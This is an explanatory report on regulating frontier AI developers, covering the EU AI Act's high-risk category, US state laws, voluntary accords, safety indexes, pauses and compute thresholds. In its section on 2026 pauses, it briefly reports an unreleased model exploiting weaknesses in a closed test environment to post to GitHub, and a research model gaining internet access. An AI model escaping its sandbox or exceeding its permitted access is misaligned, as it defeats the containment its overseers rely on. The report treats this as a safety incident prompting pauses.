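# Licensing, auditing and data transparency for frontier AI developers, and the EU AI Act's high-risk category

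## What is being regulated, and with which legal tools

Frontier AI regulation consists of existing and proposed laws for companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These companies, called frontier developers, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most proposals would require them to get permission before training or releasing a model, undergo outside examination, or publish information about their models and training data. Licensing gained wide public attention in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Congress to create an agency to license advanced AI. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) records that academics and senators from both parties made similar proposals that year.

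The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the broadest law in the field. Its "high-risk" category is defined by how AI systems are used, though many people take it to mean the most powerful models. A system for ranking job applicants is high-risk even if its abilities are modest. The Act deals with the most capable models in a separate chapter, and a frontier model is not high-risk merely because it is capable.

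### Models and systems

An AI model is a trained network, a large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An AI system is a product built on a model, with an interface and a purpose. The AI Act defines AI systems and general-purpose AI models, but not AI models in general, according to JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI*. The preamble partly fills this gap by describing models as "essential components of AI systems" that become systems only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface (*Recital 97*, as published by the Future of Life Institute). AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, have no category of their own. According to the European Commission, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system.

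Suppose a firm of ten people sells a recruitment tool. The firm pays a frontier developer for access to a language model, instructs the model to compare each CV with a job description, and adds a screen that shows managers the ranked applicants. A supermarket chain buys the tool. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Act's definitions. Under these, the frontier developer is the provider of a model and the small firm is the provider of a system, because each puts its product on the market under its own name. The supermarket chain is a deployer because it uses the system professionally. The applicants, whom a bad ranking would harm most, chose neither the model nor the tool.

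A bad ranking could start with any of the three companies. The model may have picked up a preference for certain surnames from its training data, the small firm may never have tested its instructions, and the supermarket's managers may accept the top five names without reading further. The small firm cannot inspect the training data, and the frontier developer may not know that a customer is screening job applicants. Lawmakers tightened the rules on sharing such information in July 2026. Article 25(4), as amended by the regulation in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply.

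The recruitment tool is high-risk because of its intended purpose, meaning the use that its provider describes in instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The same model in a product that summarises football reports would not trigger high-risk duties. Frontier developers can still fall into the category because most of them also sell systems, such as chatbots, which are models with an interface. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising contradicts it. The Commission would also consider whether a high-risk use is feasible and foreseeable,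 so capability matters as evidence about use. The guidelines would not bind the courts even in final form.

### The tools and when they apply

A licence is official permission that a company needs to train, release or operate a model, and that the authority can revoke. Proposals differ on what it should cover. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper on managing risks to public safety, discusses a licence to develop models, to deploy them, or both. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a scheme with two checkpoints. Before training starts, the developer and regulator prepare for a safe and secure training run. After training, the developer assembles evidence, which the regulator verifies before deciding whether to certify the model. Pre-release approval is permission that applies to the release of one model, not to the company.

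An audit is an independent examination of a company's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard. Disclosure rules require a company to publish information, such as details of its training data or its system's performance. Guha and colleagues distinguish disclosure from registration, in which the company gives the information to a regulator and the public may never see it.

Conformity assessment, a term from European product law, is the process under the AI Act of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Like a licence, it comes before sale, but the state does not necessarily grant anything. The maker of the recruitment tool would carry out the assessment itself, whereas some other products need a notified body, a private organisation that a state has authorised to check them. Liability, finally, is the duty to pay for harm one has caused, usually after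 the victim sues.

| Moment | Tools available | In the recruitment example |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Licence to train; registration of a planned training run | Frontier developer only |
| Before release | Pre-release approval of a model; conformity assessment of a system; audit; disclosure | Frontier developer for the model, small firm for the tool |
| During use | Further audits; incident reports; withdrawal of a licence | Frontier developer, small firm and supermarket |
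| After harm | Liability; fines for breaking earlier rules | Whichever company a court or regulator holds responsible |

The AI Act does not require developers to get permission to train a model, so a government that wanted to stop a dangerous training run would need another law. Article 2(8) exempts research, development and testing, except testing in real-world conditions, until a model or system reaches the market.

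Several of the tools depend on one another. An auditor who finds a fault cannot stop anything unless a regulator, customer or court acts on the finding, and a licensing authority without audits has to rely on the applicant's own claims. Disclosure can give victims evidence for a lawsuit.

### Acting before harm and after it

Licences and conformity assessments apply before harm occurs (*ex ante*). Liability applies afterwards (*ex post*), although the prospect of paying damages should also make a company more careful in advance. In the classic comparison, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) named four considerations: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

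In the standard economic model of accidents, a developer that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause spends too little on precautions. The developer spends *x* on precautions, and an accident that does harm *h* happens with probability *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises. The expected total cost to society is *x + p(x)h*. A developer that will certainly have to pay for all the harm faces the same cost, so it chooses the *x* that minimises it. A developer whose assets *a* are smaller than *h* can lose only *a*, so it minimises *x + p(x)a* and chooses a lower *x*.

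In a hypothetical case, an accident would cost $100 billion, and a $50 million safety measure would cut its probability from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The measure would reduce expected harm to society by $100 million, twice its price. But a company with $10 billion in assets can't pay more than that in damages, so the measure would reduce its expected payments by only $10 million, and it would have no reason to buy the measure to avoid liability. The chance of escaping a lawsuit has a similar effect. If the company could pay for all the harm but had only a 40% chance of facing a claim, it would expect to save $40 million and would still decline.

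Liability alone gives weak protection against harm from both frontier models and recruitment tools, for different reasons. The damage from a catastrophe caused by a frontier model could exceed what any developer owns. The maker of a recruitment tool could probably compensate one rejected applicant, but the applicant may not know that software played a part. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that a person whom a system misjudges suffers the consequences and may never learn why. An insurance requirement could help with a developer's ability to pay, but it would not help an applicant who never sues.

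The main argument for liability is that it requires the state to know relatively little. Under strict liability, where the injurer pays regardless of fault, a court needs to establish the size of the harm and who caused it. Under negligence, the court must also decide how much care was reasonable, which takes much of the same technical knowledge that a safety regulator needs. Even under strict liability, causation is hard to prove when a model, a tool and an employer's habits have all contributed to one decision. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) treats two European initiatives, the revised Product Liability Directive and an AI Liability Directive that the EU never adopted, as recognition that people harmed by AI start at an evidentiary and procedural disadvantage.

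A regulator that acts before harm occurs must know who is carrying out the risky activity, what could go wrong and which precautions work at a reasonable cost. It may be unable to learn even the first of these. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem that arises when a company uses a powerful model only internally. The regulator needs facts about training compute, capabilities and use to show that the law covers the company, but it cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law covers the company. A right to request code and model weights is of little use if the regulator has not identified the developer.

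Governments also lack AI expertise. Guha and colleagues reported in 2023 that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs went into government. They recommended that governments begin with incident reporting and with private audits under public oversight, to learn about the risks before writing detailed rules. Their longer article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), added that a rule may target the wrong thing. For example, if a would-be attacker can find pointers on Wikipedia similar to those a chatbot gives, controls on laboratories and materials may do more to prevent biological weapons than controls on language models. That comparison involved chatbots of the early ChatGPT period and is weak evidence about the models of 2026. The point about laboratories holds up better, since an attacker still needs somewhere to make the weapon.

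Audits and disclosure can give regulators and courts some of the knowledge they lack. An audit is useful partly because it is expensive. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a check that is costly to fake lets a careful company distinguish itself from a careless one. It also argues that disclosure will not give companies enough reason to prevent harm that falls mostly on outsiders who cannot observe the risk, so liability must provide that reason. This argument is persuasive for harms a company can afford to pay for. For larger harms, the case for rules in advance is stronger, provided the regulator knows enough to write them.

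*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* finds that society generally does best to use both tools when regulators have imperfect information and injurers sometimes escape suit or cannot pay. Rules can set a minimum standard, and liability can cover harms that the rule-makers did not foresee. The model does not determine how strict that standard should be for frontier AI, which depends on how much regulators know and how bad the accidents could be.

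### The AI Act in outline

According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. It sorts systems into four tiers.

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices in the top tier, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The ninth prohibition, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect in December 2026. The next tier, high-risk, covers certain safety-related uses in regulated products and listed uses in eight sensitive areas, such as CV-sorting software in employment. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight.

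The third tier carries transparency duties. Chatbot users must be told that they are not talking to a person, and deepfakes must be labelled. Everything else is minimal-risk, a tier that carries no obligations. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts this last group at 85 percent of AI systems, but the estimate dates from the preparation of the original proposal, published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

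The Council and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models to the original proposal during negotiations. It covers models that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, have further duties. The chapter's duties still apply when a developer builds its model into its own system, so one product can fall under both the model chapter and one of the tiers.

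The two sets of rules also take effect at different times. The obligations for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. The high-risk obligations were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation of July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. In the recruitment example, the frontier developer already has duties under the Act, while the high-risk requirements will not apply to the small firm's tool until December 2027.

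### Who has binding rules at the end of 2026

The EU has the widest set of legal tools. In the United States, binding rules for frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that all three laws require developers to assess severe risks, take measures against them and publish a safety framework explaining how they will do so. None of the three requires developers to obtain a licence, and only the Illinois law requires outside evaluation. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that went considerably further, in 2024.

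China has had national rules for generative AI since August 2023. A company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities, which allows the state to intervene before launch.

US federal law is unsettled. The Trump administration wants Congress to pass a light national framework that would override state AI laws (preemption), and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. Congress has not yet passed a framework, and the state laws remain in place for now. A June 2026 order invites developers to give the government access to models before release, but participation is voluntary. The order also cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing (Hoover Institution, 2026). The government has other powers, however, and in the same month it used export controls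 to block foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

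## Deciding whether self-regulation is enough

Under self-regulation, companies write, check and enforce their own rules, and the law does not punish them for breaking those rules. This is the US federal government's main approach to frontier AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies promised to set up internal safety controls, hire an outside auditor to assess them, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

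State laws add some legal force to self-regulation but let companies decide much of its content. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a policy paper from an advocacy group, argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

### The argument against self-regulation

Much of the harm from a serious accident would fall on people who have no dealings with the developer. Self-interest alone gives a developer too little reason to prevent that harm if it could not pay for all of it. This reasoning is strong for catastrophes but weak for harm to paying customers, who can leave.

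Managers who care about the public might be cautious even when their company's self-interest gives them little reason to be, but competition still gives them a reason to hurry. A company that spends three months testing a model may lose customers to a competitor that releases immediately.

Reputation could reward careful developers if outsiders could identify them, but outsiders mostly see the finished model and what the developer chooses to publish, not which tests it skipped. Some developers invite outside evaluators in, as Anthropic has done with METR, but they can withdraw a voluntary invitation at any time. Hiring an auditor does not solve the problem either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the September accord does not define who may act as an auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could audit controls it helped design, or agree to leave the largest risks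 out of its review. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter requirements.

A developer can also promise to stop if a model becomes too dangerous. But such promises usually appear in a safety framework, which the company wrote and can change. Keeping the promise is easy while the danger is distant but gets harder as a model approaches the threshold, which is when the company has the most reason to change it.

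If all this is right, self-interest, good intentions, reputation and promises will each fall short. But a law would do better only if a government can write and enforce sensible rules, and defenders of self-regulation direct much of their criticism at that assumption.

### The race as a payoff table

Suppose companies A and B have each finished a model and can either test it for three months or release it at once. The market is worth $20 billion. If they release at the same time, they split it equally, but if one releases first, it takes $16 billion and the other gets $4 billion. Each untested release also causes $10 billion of expected harm. A and B each bear $2 billion of this, through lawsuits and public distrust of the whole industry, and everyone else bears $6 billion. The table shows the results of these invented figures in billions of dollars.

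| | B tests first | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests first** | A 10, B 10, outsiders 0 | A 2, B 14, outsiders −6 |
| **A releases at once** | A 14, B 2, outsiders −6 | A 6, B 6, outsiders −12 |

If B tests, A earns 14 by releasing at once and 10 by testing. If B releases at once, A earns 6 by doing the same and 2 by testing. A does better by releasing at once whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both therefore release untested models and earn 6 each, though they would have earned 10 each if both had tested.

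Now suppose a law imposes a $5 billion fine for releasing an untested model. A's earnings from an immediate release fall from 14 to 9 if B tests, and from 6 to 1 if B does not. Testing now pays better in both cases, so both companies test, each earns 10, and neither pays the fine. This explains how a company can sincerely ask for a rule that it would not follow alone.

The fine must be larger if the regulator misses some offenders. Releasing early is worth $4 billion to a company, so the fine multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed $4 billion. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the fine must be more than $8 billion.

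A rule that binds only A is worse for A than no rule. A tests and earns 2, B earns 14, and outsiders still lose 6. American opponents of regulation often make this point about China. Claims Journal (2026) reported that when the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong new model in July 2026, Trump's adviser David Sacks blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. A country can apply the rule to every model sold there, wherever its developer is based, which would protect A in its home market but not abroad.

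The table also covers only one release, but developers release models repeatedly. A might test this time because B would otherwise stop testing in future. If A releases early, it gains 4 once but loses 4 in every later round, so the threat works if each company values the next round at least half as much as the present one. But each must be able to see whether the other tested, and a company that expects its next model to give it a lasting lead will not worry much about later rounds.

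Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, described the race in similar terms in July 2026. He wrote that developers were in an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and were not giving themselves time to deal with the risks (Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*). Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives pressed for faster testing, and that the company ignored staff concerns about security, months before a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

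### The case for self-regulation

The people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, and governments struggle to hire them. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets agencies pay civil servants. According to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, the administration replaced its first choice to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, in 2026 because of a past job at Anthropic, and the next director resigned after about three months.

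A regulator that lacks this knowledge may demand useless tests or block a safe model. The export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to disable Mythos and Fable temporarily, and the government pressed OpenAI to make significant changes to a model before release. Both companies called the government's response excessive for the safety problems it had found. They had an interest in saying so. But the government later lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, which suggests it had no settled standard.

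Companies can also act faster than regulators. A developer can add a test as soon as its researchers discover a new danger, while a federal agency usually has to publish a draft rule and wait for comments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticize voluntary commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, but accept that such commitments let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than avoiding legal trouble, and use one approach in several countries.

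Even without a regulator, a company can be sued or lose customers. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share offering, and OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident. Business customers may ask for evidence of safety before they buy. These pressures work best where customers notice the harm and the company can afford to pay for it.

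Rules can also protect the large companies they are supposed to restrain. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5 percent of its revenue on it, while a newcomer with $100 million would spend half. Thomas, who supports regulation, expects established companies to try to set the boundary of any scheme to their advantage. But the same companies dominate voluntary schemes, so self-regulation does not remove the problem. An exemption for smaller developers would do more to reduce it.

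Expertise and speed are good reasons to involve developers in designing tests, but much weaker reasons to let each developer decide alone what counts as a pass.

### How companies kept their 2023 promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting on safety.

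Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all the items separately and agreed on 75.6 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The 16 companies scored 53.3 percent on average, ranging from 13.3 percent for Apple to 83.3 percent for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, averaged 74.4 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent, so the overall mean understates how well the leading developers did. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was about 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

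A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without getting credit. Seven of the eight commitments did not require publication, and a company has good reason to keep secret how it protects its model weights. Other points were too easy to earn. Several companies passed the indicators on labelling AI-generated sound and images because they did not make any, and all 16 passed an indicator on sharing information because they belonged to a government consortium. The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did.

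The scores are therefore strong evidence that outsiders could not tell whether companies kept their promises, though only modest evidence that companies broke them. The White House had created no way to monitor the companies. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that sign them, and let the public verify compliance.

The September 2026 accord meets some of these conditions. It covers six companies, which agreed in December that each would form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Companies also continue to sign broader pledges. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those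 that signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "responsible development" that followed a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

### The AI Safety Index and the weakened pledges

A more recent comparison, the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers the developers' safety practices in general. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies. The scores run from 0 to 4.3.

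| Company | Grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

Companies scored worst on "existential safety", which includes plans to keep very capable systems under human control. None scored above D+, and six failed.

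The grades depend partly on the judges and on how much each company discloses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The four companies that ignored the survey also received the four lowest scores. Mistral, which publishes its model weights, objected that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. More than half of the companies did answer, though, after what the Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, described as little or no interest at first. Public comparison does seem to persuade some companies to disclose more.

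The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. This is the panel's most useful finding for judging self-regulation, and it is easier to check than a grade. OpenAI had moved in this direction in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework to let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

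Pausing alone can still reduce harm to the public, although developers can argue that it achieves nothing while rivals carry on. In the payoff table, a company that tests while its rival rushes earns 2 instead of 6, but it cuts the expected loss to outsiders from 12 to 6 because only one untested model reaches the market. Pausing alone would be useless to the public only if the rival's model could cause all the same harm by itself. The companies with the best safety grades have retreated from their pledges to pause, as the argument against self-regulation predicts.

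### Voluntary pauses in 2026

Developers also paused training or deployment several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in a closed test environment to post a result on GitHub, a public site for code. The company paused deployment of the model and developed new safeguards, according to Kahn. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access.

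On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

Anthropic followed on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei, who also wants legislation, said no incident had prompted the delay.

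These decisions count against the extreme version of the racing argument, in which no company ever gives up time for safety. OpenAI gave up a planned release while competing with Anthropic and Google for customers. A simple payoff table leaves out managers' consciences, staff pressure and the fear of an accident that would bring in regulators.

However, the effect on risk was probably small. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, modelled Anthropic's delay and gave a median estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and nothing stopped its rivals from training. The companies also chose the length of each pause, and no outsider could have extended one. None of the pauses tested whether a developer would stop for months and let a competitor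 take a lasting lead.

Many of the companies' own employees wanted something more dependable than self-regulation. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does a growing share of the research. These employees know conditions inside the companies, and they asked a government to help with coordination, as one would expect if acting cautiously alone puts a company at too great a disadvantage. However, the signatories may not represent their colleagues, and asking for tools to slow development is a smaller step than asking for a law that slows it.

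### An industry body under public supervision

A middle position would let the industry write rules under a government agency's supervision. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that regulates US brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises it. Thomas explains that such a body has more power than a trade association: membership is compulsory, its rules have the force of law, and the supervising agency can veto or direct its actions.

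Hassabis proposed a version for AI in July 2026. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would set benchmarks to decide which models counted as frontier models, then test those models for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. At first, developers would volunteer their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

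A few days later, Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Under the plan, an independent regulator would report to the SEC, and AI companies and Wall Street firms would help set the standards. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the regulator's tests, funding and the SEC's exact role were still unclear. The administration also circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The September accord did not create such a body.

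Hassabis's proposal appealed to people who rarely agree. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the first day.

During the voluntary phase, Hassabis's plan would leave developers' incentives almost unchanged, because a developer that waited 30 days could still lose customers to one that did not. Those incentives would change once every developer had to pass the tests. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with volunteers but called for a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Hassabis's essay gives no date for making the tests mandatory and does not name who would decide that they work.

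Critics of self-regulation can also point to FINRA's record. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", it labelled none. The consulting firm SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to deserve the label, though SLCG works for firms involved in securities lawsuits. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (Steele, 2026) draws on financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

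Thomas proposes several defences against industry capture. The board would have two or three more independent members than industry members; FINRA's has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. The government supervisor could demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the self-regulatory body failed to produce an adequate one. The supervisor could also punish developers directly. A levy on companies that supply computing power would pay for the scheme, so that no single developer had much influence over the budget. Most of this, including compulsory membership and an antitrust exemption for competitors that coordinate on safety, would need an act of Congress.

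An industry body would need those powers to combine the companies' expertise with rules that also bind their rivals. Otherwise, it would be another voluntary scheme, though with better tests.

The European Union already has binding rules, so its advisers have concentrated on enforcement. On 16 November 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, issued a joint statement with the EU's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the two groups argue that traditional safeguards are no longer enough and recommend that the EU enforce the AI Act effectively without weakening existing law. They would let lower-risk uses advance quickly but want stronger testing and human oversight for highly autonomous systems and deployments that are hard to reverse. They also want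 Europe to build its own capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it.

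## Deciding which developers the rules cover

A binding rule must define which companies it covers. Lawmakers can set the threshold by training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model), by a company's revenue or spending, or by what a model can do in tests. They can also regulate the company as a whole, so that once its size or spending qualifies it, the rules cover all its risky work, including work on models below a compute threshold.

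### Counting training compute

As a rule of thumb, training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about:

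6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The training compute in this example is above the 10^25 operations at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, but only about a third of California's threshold of 10^26. The developer would need to train a model with the same number of parameters on about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold. The example resembles Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for which the research group Epoch AI calculates 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

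Some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so estimates of their training compute depend on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which matches the developer's figure as cited in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Counting all of them would give about 6 × 10^25, which would put the model above the EU threshold instead of below it.

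Developers can calculate a model's compute before training it and know which rules will apply, which is the main advantage of using compute as a threshold. Compute is harder for outsiders to determine. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated were trained with 10^25 operations or more, and another 22 that it could not confidently place below that level. Where developers published too little, it inferred compute from test scores. This method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which could easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

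### The California and New York laws

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and the attorney general could have sued for damages. The bill also would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and placed duties on compute providers and auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

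A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill by the same senator. It kept the compute threshold but dropped the shutdown rule, which CSIS found in none of the newer state bills it compared. New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment then replaced this test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The table compares the final laws, using the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

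| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one occurred |
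| Deadline if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Both laws focus on catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

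Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and justify any material change within 30 days. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and, roughly every three months, send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

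The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. The fines also apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must report an incident, but neither law's penalty clause applies if it doesn't.

New York adds a requirement a little like a licence. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years. But the statement mainly gives owners, addresses and contacts, and the state does not judge whether the model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported in September that the office in charge had made its first full-time hire. Governor Kathy Hochul said at the time that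 the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", an idea that California had abandoned. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Regulating the company as a whole

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, is the best-known argument for regulating companies. Its sample rule would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is meant only as an illustration.

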